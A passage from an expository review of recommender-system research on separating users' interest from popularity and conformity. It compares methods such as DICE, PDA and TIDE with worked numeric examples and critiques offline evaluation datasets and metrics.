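| DRanker | Labels from a popularity threshold | Separate labels | The popularity component is left out |
| InvCF | Choices, with interaction counts as the only input to the popularity branch | Swaps and a distance correlation penalty | Preference branch |
| OrDA | Clicks, with user information as the only input to the habit branch | Penalty on vectors that are not perpendicular | Interest branch |
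| CDRSB | Ratings or choices, and whether a friend chose the item | Mutual information penalty | Interest plus weighted social influence |
| Session-based method | The next item in the session | Discrepancy loss | Both branches combined |

### What independence between branches guarantees

If people's true interest is unrelated to popularity, a penalty that makes the branches independent removes only popularity information that has leaked into the interest branch. But good items and items that suit common tastes tend to sell well, so interest and popularity are often correlated. In that case, the penalty also removes part of the interest signal.

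Suppose a customer's true interest in four bicycles has a correlation of 0.6 with their popularity. The last column shows what is left after subtracting the part of her interest that a straight line through the popularity values would predict:

| Bicycle | Popularity | True interest | Interest unrelated to popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
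| D | 4 | 3 | −0.4 |

The numbers in the last column are uncorrelated with popularity, but they wrongly rank bicycle A above bicycle D, which the customer likes more. D lost points for being popular, even though nobody in this example is conforming.

Full independence would impose this on every customer. If the items' interest vectors contain no information about popularity, no score calculated from them and a customer's own vector can contain any. The model could not represent the sports enthusiast whose own taste is for the best-selling kind of bicycle. Real penalties usually have limited weight and don't achieve full independence, so they remove only some of this interest, but a stronger penalty removes more.

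InvCF illustrates the conflict because Zhang and colleagues state its two principles formally. The first is that once you know a person's preference for an item, its popularity doesn't help predict whether they will choose it. The second is that preference and popularity are independent. Together they imply that popularity doesn't help predict what people choose at all. That can't be true of the training data, where popularity is a count of those choices. Zhang and colleagues offer the principles as goals for a model and acknowledge that preference and popularity are correlated in practice, in a way that shifts over time. Losing some real but unstable preference may be worthwhile for their purpose, but it is less so for someone who wants to know what people like today.

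Tests of OrDA provide some evidence that a separation penalty can destroy useful information. The method uses a gate to decide how much of each piece of user information goes to each tower. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the gate with inputs shared by both towers, accuracy fell slightly below that of a plain model with no correction for habit. They blame the penalty, which they say reduced the shared user information to zeros or noise. Age, for example, might help predict both habit and interest, but strict separation would not let both towers use it. The explanation is plausible, although the accuracy scores alone don't establish it.

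Some penalties don't even guarantee independence, because two vectors can be perpendicular and still contain the same information. For example, if one branch represents a user as (3, 1) and the other as (−1, 3), the vectors are perpendicular, but each can be calculated from the other by a quarter turn. Zhang and colleagues found that the similarity between OrDA's interest and habit vectors was close to zero. This confirms that the penalty worked as designed, but doesn't show that one branch contains interest and the other habit.

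Even true independence doesn't ensure that one branch captures interest and the other captures popularity. A model could satisfy the penalty by giving every item the same popularity vector, which is independent of everything, and leaving the interest branch unchanged. The prediction losses discourage this, but the penalty doesn't. The interest branch could also be independent of overall popularity and still contain conformity to a few friends.

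A penalty on popularity would do less damage if it applied only to the part that comes from conformity, not the part that comes from quality. To build one, a designer would first have to separate the two parts.

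## Should popularity be removed, kept or divided again?

Some researchers think a recommender should ignore popularity, so several two-branch models rank items by interest alone. Others would keep popularity because it contains evidence of quality and current trends. A third group would divide it into quality and conformity and keep only the quality. The three groups disagree partly about facts, such as how much a sales figure reveals about a product, and partly about what counts as a preference.

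### The case for removing popularity

A best-seller scores highly for nearly every customer, so recommending it requires almost no knowledge of a customer's taste. If the score comes mainly from earlier recommendations and buyers copying each other, removing popularity makes room for items that suit the individual customer.

Another argument for removing popularity concerns its effects on musicians rather than the listener's taste. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that streaming platforms typically pay creators according to how much people consume their work. A recommender that favours hits therefore reduces the income of lesser-known musicians, and can reinforce the under-representation of female artists. These are reasons to recommend fewer hits even if every listener sincerely prefers hits, but they don't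 show that popularity hides anyone's taste.

Removing popularity equally for everyone can also harm people who like popular things. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 32,823 users of the film site Douban made at least half their clicks on the most popular 10% of films, while 14,975 did not. About two-thirds of users moved from one group to the other over time. The paper's method, CausalEPP, therefore calculates the share of each user's recent clicks that went to currently popular items, and recommends popular items more readily to users with a high share.

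That share reflects both people's taste and what the site showed them. And if the top tenth of films gets well over half of all clicks, even someone with no special liking for popular films will probably be placed in the larger group.

### Keeping popularity: PDA

Some items are popular because they are good or fit a current trend, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, argue that a recommender should use this. Popularity affects the log by making the system more likely to show an item and making people who see the item more likely to choose it. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause of exposure and choice. The paper's method, Popularity-bias Deconfounding and Adjusting (PDA), cuts the path from popularity to exposure and keeps the path to choice.

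Suppose a customer has a 30% chance of buying bicycle A when it is popular and a 10% chance when it isn't. For bicycle B the chances are 36% and 12%, so B suits her better at either level of popularity. But A was popular on 90% of the occasions when the shop displayed it, and B on only 10%. The average chances in the log are

A: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%

B: 0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 12% = 14.4%

A model trained on this log puts A first. The adjustment gives both bicycles the same mix of popularity. If popular items make up 20% of the catalogue, the averages become

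A: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

B: 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 12% = 16.8%

and B comes first. If popularity is the only confounder, these are the averages the shop would see if it displayed bicycles without regard to their popularity.

In the example, popularity triples the chance of a purchase for both bicycles. PDA likewise treats popularity as a multiplier:

score = ELU′(match) × popularity^γ

Popularity is the item's share of all interactions in the current period, and γ sets how strongly popularity affects the score. ELU′(x) equals x + 1 when x is positive and e^x otherwise, which keeps the first factor above zero. With this formula, the adjustment multiplies every item's score by the same number, so it can't change their order. The system can therefore train on the full score and then rank by ELU′(match).

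Stopping there would remove popularity from the ranking. PDA instead puts it back in the form of a forecast:

forecast popularity = latest share + α × (latest share − previous share)

Here is an example with γ = 0.2 and α = 1:

| Bicycle | ELU′(match) | Previous share | Latest share | Forecast share | Score with latest share | Score with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 2.0 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
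| Newcomer | 2.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The old favourite ranks first on the latest sales, although the newcomer is the better match. The newcomer's sales are rising, so it ranks first on the forecast.

This is a sensible way to predict what people will choose next. Whether it gives them what they want depends on why the newcomer is selling, and the forecast doesn't distinguish a rise caused by good reviews from one caused by imitation. γ is also the same for all customers, so the sports enthusiast and the office worker get the same boost for best-sellers. Zhang and colleagues chose γ by testing which values ranked items best, so it doesn't measure how much people conform.

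Like the other models, PDA needs data on items at different levels of popularity. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each period's popularity with a single figure for the whole training set, PDA's rankings became far worse.

They also argue that DICE suppresses popular items too much. They sorted items into ten groups by popularity, each with the same total number of interactions, and counted how often each method recommended items from each group. On two short-video datasets, DICE recommended the most popular groups less often than their share of the training data, and moderately popular groups more often. Ranking by PDA's match alone came closest to the training shares. These results show that DICE does more than stop a recommender from amplifying popularity. But the training shares partly reflect earlier exposure and conformity, so recommending popular items less often than those shares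 isn't necessarily too much suppression.

### Dividing popularity: TIDE

Zhao and colleagues object in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* that PDA's forecast brings back conformity along with quality. They try to bring back only the quality with their method, TIDE. It relies on the hypothesis that an item's quality stays constant while conformity towards it rises and falls with recent clicks.

TIDE gives each item a fixed quality, q, and calculates its conformity effect, c, from the ages of its past clicks:

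c = β × sum over past clicks of e^(−age of click / τ)

β is a separate number for each item, because people may follow the crowd more when choosing soap operas than when choosing science documentaries. τ controls how quickly old clicks lose their influence. Zhao and colleagues set it to 10 million, which is about 116 days if the time stamps are in seconds. A click of that age counts 37% as much as one from today.

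An ordinary backbone supplies the match, m, between user and item. The full score is

score = tanh(q + c) × softplus(m)

where tanh squeezes the sum of quality and conformity into the range from 0 to 1, and softplus(m) = ln(1 + e^m) keeps the match positive. TIDE learns from clicks using this full score and then sets c to 0 when it makes recommendations.

Suppose two bicycles match a customer equally well, with m = 0 and therefore softplus(m) = 0.693. A is mediocre but in fashion, and B is good but currently sells little:

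| Bicycle | Quality (q) | Conformity (c) | Score in training | Score when recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.578 | 0.137 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.496 | 0.460 |

A's training score is tanh(1.2) × 0.693 = 0.834 × 0.693 = 0.578. A leads while the fashion counts but falls far behind B once c is 0. Removing popularity would have given the two bicycles equal scores, since they match the customer equally well.

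The model has to infer q and c from each item's history. Training raises a bicycle's β if people choose it more readily after a burst of sales, and raises its q if they choose it readily even when few others have bought it recently. If a bicycle sells steadily, its c hardly changes, so the data determine the sum q + c but not q and c separately.

Items that are always in fashion pose another difficulty, because tanh flattens as it approaches 1. Its slope is 0.79 when q + c is 0.5, but only 0.01 when q + c is 3. Training then barely changes q, so the quality estimates may be least reliable for the most popular items. Tan and colleagues also criticise TIDE for using the same c for every customer, which means it can estimate how fashionable a bicycle is but not which buyers cared about that.

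Zhao and colleagues support their hypothesis with the finding that, for many films, ratings were lower when the film had attracted more clicks over the previous six months. They take this as a sign that conformity leads people to films they don't much like. But the pattern could have other causes. A film's keenest fans may seek it out when few others are watching, while an advertising campaign may bring in people who are less likely to enjoy it.

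The learned values of q agree only slightly with average ratings. For two randomly chosen items in Amazon's CD data, q gives the same order as the ratings about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. Popularity does so about 47% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. So q is a better guide to quality than popularity, but still a rough one.

### Does quality stay constant?

The hypothesis is plausible for films and CDs, which don't change after their release. But an item's usefulness can change even when the item doesn't. For example, few people want a down jacket in July, though it is as well made then as in January.

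*Seasonal Relevance in E-Commerce Search* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a study of fashion products at Amazon, shows how large such changes can be. After correction for the shop's total sales in each month, 32% of a small down jacket's yearly sales came in January and 0.2% in July. The obvious cause is the weather. TIDE would count a rise in recent clicks as conformity and set it to 0, so the jacket's quality score would be the same all year. A τ of about four months makes this mistake likely, because c then rises and falls roughly with the seasons.

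Yang and colleagues estimate that 39% of searches take place in a month when the query is highly seasonal. Their threshold for "highly" is low, since a month qualifies with more than 9% of the query's yearly volume and an even spread would give 8.3%. Their experiment on 784 million searches is better evidence that seasons matter, because adding seasonal information to the ranking raised purchases by 2.2%. The system predicted each product's season from its title, so the gain didn't depend on data about recent sales.

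Season doesn't explain every change in sales either. The same jacket in size XL sold best in November, although the two sizes have the same quality and suit the same weather. Some of the variation is probably noise, which TIDE doesn't model separately.

A news item can lose its value within hours. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (Ryu, Ko and Kim, 2025) reports that about 80% of the articles in MIND, a large dataset of news clicks, received their last click within 48 hours of publication. On Netflix, by contrast, 80% of interactions were spread over an average of 32 months. The time also depends on the subject. In another news dataset, sports stories collected 90% of their clicks in about 10 hours, while consumer stories took more than two weeks. The text of a match report is the same a month later, but a recommender that still gave it the same quality score would be of little use.

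News researchers therefore treat recent popularity as a useful signal. *On the Overlooked Significance of Underutilized Contextual Features* (2021) defines an article's "trendiness" as

trendiness = sum over past clicks of e^(−α × age of click)

Apart from the multiplier β, this is TIDE's formula for conformity. TIDE removes this quantity to improve its recommendations, while the other method adds it for the same purpose. *PP-Rec* (2021) also keeps popularity in its news rankings, and predicts it from an article's content, age and recent click rate.

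A shop could partly fix TIDE by using sales from earlier years to let quality vary with the calendar, so that c would contain only departures from the usual pattern. That wouldn't work for breaking news, which has no data from earlier years. If a story about an earthquake suddenly attracts readers, you can't tell from the timing of the clicks whether people read it because the event matters or because everyone else was reading about it.

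### When following others helps

TIDE treats conformity as harmful, but following others can lead people to better items. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, use a simple model to find out when. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1. At each step, a user chooses by popularity with probability β and by quality with probability 1 − β (this β is unrelated to TIDE's). A user who chooses by popularity picks an item with a probability proportional to

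1 / rank^α

where rank is the item's place in the popularity ranking. When α is 1, the top item is ten times as likely a choice as the tenth. When α is 3, it is a thousand times as likely. Nematzadeh and colleagues call α the cost of exploration, because people look further down the list when it is low.

When popularity has no influence, the average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67. When choices depend only on popularity, it is 0.5, no better than choosing at random. Average quality is highest between these extremes, with α at 1 and β at about 0.4. Individual judgement in the model is imprecise, since an item of quality 0.9 is only three times as likely to be chosen as one of quality 0.3. The popularity ranking pools many such judgements, so following it some of the time gives better results than relying on individual judgement alone.

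The benefit disappears if α is too low or too high. When α is low, people who follow popularity choose almost at random. When it is high, they all choose the few items that happened to lead early on, and the ranking settles before the better items can catch up. Even at the best setting, popularity becomes a slightly less accurate guide to how all the items rank by quality.

Everyone in the model agrees on what is good, so the model supports using popularity as evidence of general quality, but not of how well an item suits one person's taste. It also doesn't show which values of α and β describe a real website.

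*Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016) reports an experiment that measured how much people learned from explanations that others had voted for. This avoids a weakness of studies such as Music Lab, which define quality as popularity among people who can't see others' choices. That definition rules out the possibility that seeing those choices leads people to better items.

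One experiment used two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art, with 1,211 paid participants. Ten people in each course wrote explanations. Groups of 25 then voted for those they found good. In each course, three groups saw the running vote counts and one did not. Groups of about 100 new participants then studied the two winning explanations for each lesson and took a test.

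Participants reported learning more from the explanations chosen with visible votes than from those chosen with hidden votes. Their test scores were also higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professors who graded the explanations found no clear difference in quality between the two sets.

The advantage in reported learning is modest evidence that visible votes help. Each course had only one group with hidden votes, and that group may have made an unlucky selection. The groups with visible votes also saw the explanations sorted by votes, while the hidden-vote group saw them in random order, so the vote counts may not have caused the advantage. Celis and colleagues suspect that helpful herding drew attention to good explanations, but say the mechanism remains unclear.

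Whether following others is good for people also depends on what they get out of it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, distinguish two kinds of user who favour popular items. Some care only about quality but can't judge it in advance, so they use popularity as evidence. Others value popularity in itself, for example because they can discuss a popular film with more friends. Both kinds make the same choices in the paper's model, where an item's appeal is the sum of its quality (including how well it suits the user), its popularity and its position on the page.

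Users who want quality and users who enjoy popularity need different recommendations. A recommender that doesn't account for the influence of popularity, and treats every choice as a sign of quality, will rate some popular but poor items as good. This does significant harm to users who want quality, but it may work reasonably well for users who enjoy popularity, since it recommends popular items to them.

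Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that a recommender can't always learn which items are better. In their model, the influence of popularity rises with each choice until it reaches a ceiling. After that, choices reveal only the sum of quality and popularity's influence, so a recommender can keep making the same mistake forever. But if the features that determine each of the two vary separately enough across users, a recommender that also tries out uncertain items can learn to distinguish quality from popularity's influence.

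### A distortion or a preference?

Suppose Maya enjoys watching whatever series her friends are watching because they talk about it the next day. Her choice is partly conformity, but it may still reflect what she wants.

One answer is that her friends distort the evidence about her taste. On this view, she enjoys talking with them about a series, rather than the series itself. If her friends all watch a hospital drama and a recommender infers that she likes hospital dramas, it will suggest others that none of her friends watch, and she may not enjoy them. A designer who accepts this answer would rank by interest, perhaps with quality added, and leave conformity out, as TIDE does when it sets c to 0. The designer might also hide viewing figures, so that her future choices reveal more about her own taste.

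The other answer is that watching with friends is a preference like any other. Maya has a good reason for her choice and would probably defend it if asked. A more radical version holds that people have no independent taste for a model to recover. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) models people's tastes as coming mostly from social influences. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly argues that preferences change with experience and social interaction.

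This radical version blurs a useful distinction between where a taste came from and what it depends on now. Maya may have learned to love jazz from her parents and still love it when nobody else is listening. She may stop liking the hospital drama when her friends switch to something else. Both tastes are social in origin, but only her love of jazz is a stable guide to what she will enjoy alone.

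A designer who accepts the second answer would still want to separate interest from conformity, because the two call for different recommendations. But the conformity branch would now help rank the items. It should use what Maya's friends are watching now, since she may know no one to discuss a series with even if it has ten million viewers.

Some people seem to value popularity more generally, and Schirmer and colleagues' method, SPREE, can serve them by adjusting a recommender so that the mix of popular and obscure items it suggests is close to the mix in each user's history. A listener who likes both big hits and very obscure songs can then be offered both, whereas a method that matched only average popularity might suggest moderately popular songs. But because SPREE uses the history as its standard, it will preserve the effect of any earlier recommendations that pushed someone towards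 hits.

Researchers disagree about how often people value shared consumption in itself. Weather offers a good test because a rainy weekend can fill cinemas without revealing anything about the films. *Something to Talk About* (Gilchrist and Sands, 2016) found that extra opening-weekend audiences due to the weather doubled over the next five weekends. The effect was almost entirely local and didn't depend on the film's quality, which fits a desire to share the experience. *Social Learning and Peer Effects in Consumption* (Moretti, 2011) found that audiences did not respond to surprises in first-week sales caused by the weather. Moretti concludes that people learn about quality from one another, and that this accounts for 38% of sales for a typical film that opens better than expected. This test could separate the two motives, but the studies conflict on its result, so film sales don't yet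 settle how common Maya's motive is.

People can also join in with others and wish that nobody had started. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, students benefited from the platforms. The benefit became a loss once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Some active users would have preferred that the platform didn't exist. If Maya watches the drama only because she would feel left out otherwise, her viewing is a sensible response to her friends' behaviour, but it isn't evidence that she is glad they all watch it.

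Nobody can tell from a log which of these descriptions fits Maya. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that designers still have to make moral choices when they combine people's preferences by a formal rule. A designer can leave part of the choice to Maya, for example by showing what her friends are watching in a separate row that she can turn off. That would respect her wish to join in without treating the hospital drama as her own taste.

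## How can recovered preference be measured?

No dataset labels whether a click or purchase came from interest or conformity. Zheng and colleagues list this lack of labels among the main difficulties DICE had to overcome. Researchers therefore judge models against something they can observe, such as later clicks, ratings of random items or survey answers. These substitutes differ from interest in different ways, and some are still affected by the conformity the model was meant to remove.

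### Later clicks

The usual test is to hide part of the log during training and check whether the model predicts it. For TIDE, Zhao and colleagues divided each dataset into ten periods of equal length, trained on the first nine and tested on the tenth. This measures how well a model predicts behaviour, including any behaviour that reflects conformity.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test based on people's ratings in the tenth period. Adding PDA's popularity forecast improved predictions of later clicks on all three datasets but gave mixed results on the ratings test, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

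In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked whether ordinary tests pick the right models. They ranked about 100 versions of 45 models twice, once by an ordinary test and once by a much fuller record of what people liked. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

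For films, the fuller record came from 51 MovieLens users who said how much they wanted to watch each film in a set. Parajuli and colleagues tried 27 versions of the ordinary test. The highest τ was 0.29 for lists of 10 films and 0.43 for lists of 100, so the two rankings agreed on at most about 65% and 72% of pairs of models. The model whose lists of 10 best matched users' stated interest ranked no higher than 23rd in any version of the ordinary test.

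The result was worse on KuaiRec, a dataset in which nearly every user watched every video. There τ ranged from −0.17 to −0.59, so the ordinary test tended to favour the models that did worse on the full record. Parajuli and colleagues suggest several reasons specific to this dataset, including that they couldn't split it by time and that some of the models had to treat viewing time as a rating. The reversal may therefore not occur elsewhere, but it shows that a good score on hidden clicks can be badly misleading.

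### Test data with popularity evened out

To make popularity less helpful in their test, Zheng and colleagues set aside 40% of the records, favouring those of less popular films. A record's chance of being chosen fell as the film's popularity rose, and was capped at 90%. Half of the chosen records became the test data, and the rest went into validation and training. Entropy, which measures how evenly the records are spread over the films, was 6.22 for the MovieLens training data and 7.97 for the test data. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an equal spread over about 500 films in training and about 2,900 in the test.

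They treat the test data as what people would choose if a recommender showed them films at random. But this kind of sampling changes only how many records of each film enter the test, not the reasons behind them. Suppose conformity explains 800 of a best-selling bicycle's 1,000 sales and 10 of a niche model's 100, and the sampler keeps 9% of the best-seller's records and 90% of the niche model's:

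| | Best-seller | Niche model |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the log | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sales due to conformity | 800 (80%) | 10 (10%) |
| Sales in the test data | 90 | 90 |
| Test sales due to conformity, on average | 72 (80%) | 9 (10%) |

The sampling makes the two bicycles equally popular in the test data, but conformity still explains 80% of the best-seller's test sales. The test counts the best-seller as relevant to everyone who bought it, so a model can score higher by learning which customers follow the crowd. If quality also raised the best-seller's sales, the sampling has removed that advantage too. The test therefore rewards almost any method that ranks popular items lower, on whatever basis, and a high score is only weak evidence that the method has recovered customers' interests.

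A more careful resampling method can correct for people choosing what to rate. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sorts the records into groups by a biasing factor and uses an optimiser to set how heavily to sample each group. The chosen weights make clicks depend on that factor as little as possible, given the item's relevant features, while keeping the clicks predictable. The paper tests this on Coat, a small dataset in which people rated both coats they had picked and coats picked at random. Among the random coats, the model identified 22.1% of those that people liked. The estimated figure was 69.8% with ordinary test data and 23.9% with the resampled data.

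The resampled estimate is far better, but the comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether resampling ranks several models correctly. The weights also apply to whole groups of records, so conformity within a group remains, as it did with the best-seller.

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by generating part of the data themselves. In *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can determine what an unbiased model would have learned from biased data alone. They therefore also generate artificial clicks and control the strength of the popularity bias, which lets them measure how well a method performs as the bias grows. But the researchers decide how popularity affects a click, and a method built on the same assumption has an advantage it may not have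 with real customers.

### Random exposure

Several datasets contain feedback on items that neither the user nor a recommender chose:

| Dataset | People | Random items | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 radio listeners | 10 songs each, from 1,000 | One to five stars |
| Coat | 290 paid participants | 16 coats each, from 300 | One to five stars |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 users of a video app | About 43 videos each, from 7,583 | 12 signals, including clicks, likes and viewing time |

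The random ratings in Yahoo! R3 come from Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. In 2006 they recruited users of LaunchCast, an internet radio service, and asked each to rate ten randomly chosen songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the same people had chosen to rate. About 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. When someone had rated the same song both in the survey and by choice, the two ratings usually agreed, so the gap seems to come from which songs people choose to rate and not from stricter rating during the survey.

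Random selection removes a large distortion, but not the influence of reputation. Marlin and colleagues gave listeners the artist and title of each song, along with a 30-second clip they could play before rating, so someone could give a famous song four stars without playing it. All 1,000 songs also had at least 500 earlier ratings, so the data contain no very obscure music.

Coat has the opposite problem. Schnabel and colleagues asked people to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated online shop, then had them rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The shop had no real crowd of buyers, so both sets of ratings are probably almost free of conformity. Because the first set serves as the training data, a method would have hardly any conformity to remove, and Coat is probably a poor test of whether it can.

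*KuaiRand* is larger and closer to ordinary use. For two weeks in 2022, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the recommended videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou with random ones and collected about 1.2 million reactions from users who didn't know they were in a test. Some other datasets have more random exposures, but they lack user identities, so they can't be used to test whether a model has learned one person's taste. A drawback of the natural setting is that users could respond to any signs of popularity the app displayed with a video.

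A person shown a famous film at random still knows that it is famous, and that can still influence their rating. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, argue that this kind of influence is fundamentally different from selection bias, which is about who rates what. Random exposure is therefore a good test for a model meant to correct for exposure, but a model meant to remove conformity needs a further test.

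### A matrix with almost no gaps

Even with random exposure, researchers know what each person thinks of only a few items. In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) filled 99.6% of the user-item matrix for 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos. They selected users who had already watched many of the same videos, then spent 15 days inserting the missing ones into those users' feeds. The remaining gaps exist because some users had blocked certain video creators.

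KuaiRec acknowledges that selecting videos many people had already watched favours popular ones. It also measures preference indirectly. Likes were too rare to use, so a video counts as a success if the user's total viewing time was more than twice the video's length. That threshold is much easier to reach with a ten-second clip than with a five-minute film.

One result from Parajuli and colleagues suggests that a model may do well on this test without capturing much personal taste. A simple model that uses only averages for each user and each video, and so ranks the videos in the same order for everyone, reached an NDCG@10 of 0.654 on the full matrix, compared with 0.672 for the best model. The videos it ranks highest may be better, shorter or more fashionable, and viewing times alone don't show which.

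### Recall on a handful of random items

*Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies a separate problem in how researchers calculate scores on random-exposure data. On Yahoo! R3, the usual Recall@5 ranks only the songs randomly selected for each listener, then measures the share of the songs they liked that land in the top five. With ten songs, a random ranking would score 50% on average, but a real recommender chooses its five from all 1,000 songs, where a random ranking would score 0.5%.

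Wang and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible rankings, Recall on the sample matches Recall on a much longer list from the full catalogue:

length of the full list = length of the sample list × (items in the catalogue / items in the sample)

For Yahoo! R3 this gives 5 × 1,000/10 = 500. The usual score mainly measures whether a model ranks liked songs in the top half of the catalogue, but few listeners would scroll through 500 recommendations. On KuaiRec, where the true Recall is available, the usual score's correlation with Recall was above 0.9 for lists longer than 100 videos but below 0.6 for lists shorter than ten.

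Their correction uses the same random ratings in a different way:

1. Rank the whole catalogue for each listener.
2. Find the score of the song in place K + 1, just below the cut-off.
3. Calculate the share of the listener's liked random songs that score higher than that.
4. Average this share over all listeners.

Because the songs are a random sample, the ones the listener likes represent all the songs she would like, and the estimate is right on average. Suppose she likes two of her ten songs. One model ranks them 3rd and 400th in the catalogue, another ranks them 90th and 120th, and both rank the other eight lower. The usual Recall@5 is 100% for both models because it is calculated from the ranking of the ten songs alone. The corrected figure is calculated from the catalogue ranks, so it is 50% for the first model, which has one of the two songs in its top five, and zero for the second,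 which has neither.

They then re-evaluated plain matrix factorisation and four methods built on it: inverse propensity weighting; a doubly robust method, which combines such weights with predicted errors; AutoDebias, which learns its corrections from data; and DNS, which changes how training picks negative items.

| Method | Yahoo! R3, corrected | Yahoo! R3, usual | KuaiRec, corrected | KuaiRec, true | KuaiRec, usual |
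|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0131 | 0.7085 | 0.0267 | 0.0257 | 0.4859 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0095 | 0.6572 | 0.0273 | 0.0266 | 0.4889 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0075 | 0.7195 | 0.0267 | 0.0262 | 0.4849 |
| AutoDebias | 0.0550 | 0.8085 | 0.0323 | 0.0317 | 0.5181 |
| DNS | 0.0490 | 0.8330 | 0.0245 | 0.0237 | 0.5288 |

All the figures are Recall@5. On KuaiRec, DNS ranks first on the usual score but has the lowest true Recall of the five methods. The corrected estimates are within 0.001 of the true values. On Yahoo! R3, the usual score puts the doubly robust method ahead of plain matrix factorisation, but the corrected score puts both it and inverse propensity weighting well behind. AutoDebias and DNS do about four times as well as the plain model, so the correction doesn't show that debiasing fails in general. It does cast doubt on any ranking of methods that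 relies on the usual score.

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. The Yahoo! R3 test has 48,600 random ratings, and each random song has a 0.5% chance of being in a model's top five for that listener, so only about 243 ratings fall inside the lists that the corrected score measures. Wang and colleagues report that their results are statistically significant, but small differences between methods still warrant caution. None of the five methods has separate branches for interest and conformity, so the re-evaluation does not directly test DICE or its successors. The correction also does not adjust the ratings themselves, so a listener who gave a song four stars because it was famous still counts as liking it.

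### Ratings after use and surveys

People know more about an item after using it than after only seeing it in a list, so the rating test for TIDE ranks only the items that someone rated in the final period and checks whether the top three received high ratings. This can distinguish satisfied buyers from disappointed ones. But it leaves out everything the person never tried, so finding the sports enthusiast a better bicycle than the one he bought doesn't raise a model's score.

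*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* describes how a personalised recommendation can distort the rating someone gives even after using the item. A platform that wants ratings for a test should therefore collect them before showing the user any score.

Surveys can cover items that people haven't tried. The 51 MovieLens users, for example, judged films that several algorithms had recommended. They weren't asked about films that no algorithm picked, and Parajuli and colleagues suspect that the selection leaned towards popular films. People who say they want to watch a film are also predicting that they will enjoy it, and they may want to watch it because others have. Stated interest can therefore contain as much conformity as a click does, unless researchers also ask what people knew about the film's popularity.

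### What do the branches contain?

All these tests score a model's final recommendations, so some researchers have also examined the branches separately.

Zheng and colleagues made recommendations from each of DICE's branches alone and compared them with a list of the most popular films. They measured overlap by dividing the number of films that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The overlap for the conformity branch was about 0.5 with lists of 40 films or more, which means two lists of 40 shared about 27 films. The overlap for the interest branch was almost zero.

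The first figure, which they take as proof that the conformity branch captures conformity, shows that the branch's training worked. DICE's conformity loss trains the branch to score the more popular of two films higher, whichever one the user chose. The overlap would have been much the same if nobody in the data had ever followed the crowd.

The interest branch's result is harder to interpret, because ignoring popularity and avoiding popular films would both produce an overlap of almost zero. The dataset has 4,819 films, so a list of 40 picked without regard to popularity would share, on average, about a third of one film with the top 40. A branch that had learned to avoid popular films would share none. If good films tend to be popular, a branch that captured interest well should overlap with the popular list somewhat more than a random list does, and the near-zero result would suggest that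 this branch captured interest poorly.

Correlating each user's interest scores with popularity over the whole catalogue would be more informative. A correlation near zero would suggest indifference to popularity, and a clearly negative one would suggest that training had biased the branch against popular films. Zheng and colleagues also published maps of the interest vectors in which popular and unpopular films are mixed together. The maps reduce many dimensions to two, so the full vectors may still contain information about popularity. Training a simple model to predict popularity from the full vectors would show how much.

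TIDE's quality parameter has an outside measure to agree with, since people rated the items. Zhao and colleagues compared the order of items by learned quality with their order by average rating, again using Kendall's τ:

| Dataset | Learned quality and average rating | Popularity and average rating | Interactions per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douban films | 0.127 | 0.038 | 276 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.104 | −0.065 | 17 |
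| Ciao reviews | 0.081 | −0.034 | 13 |

Learned quality and average ratings put only 54% to 56% of item pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement must come from the ratings, since an average of only 13 or 17 ratings is noisy. Noisy ratings can't be the main explanation for Douban, which has 276 interactions per item and a τ of only 0.127. The relationship looks much clearer when Zhao and colleagues sort Douban films by learned quality and plot average ratings for 30 groups, but averaging hides each film's error, and a recommender has to rank single films. On Ciao, giving every item the same quality worked about as well as learning it.

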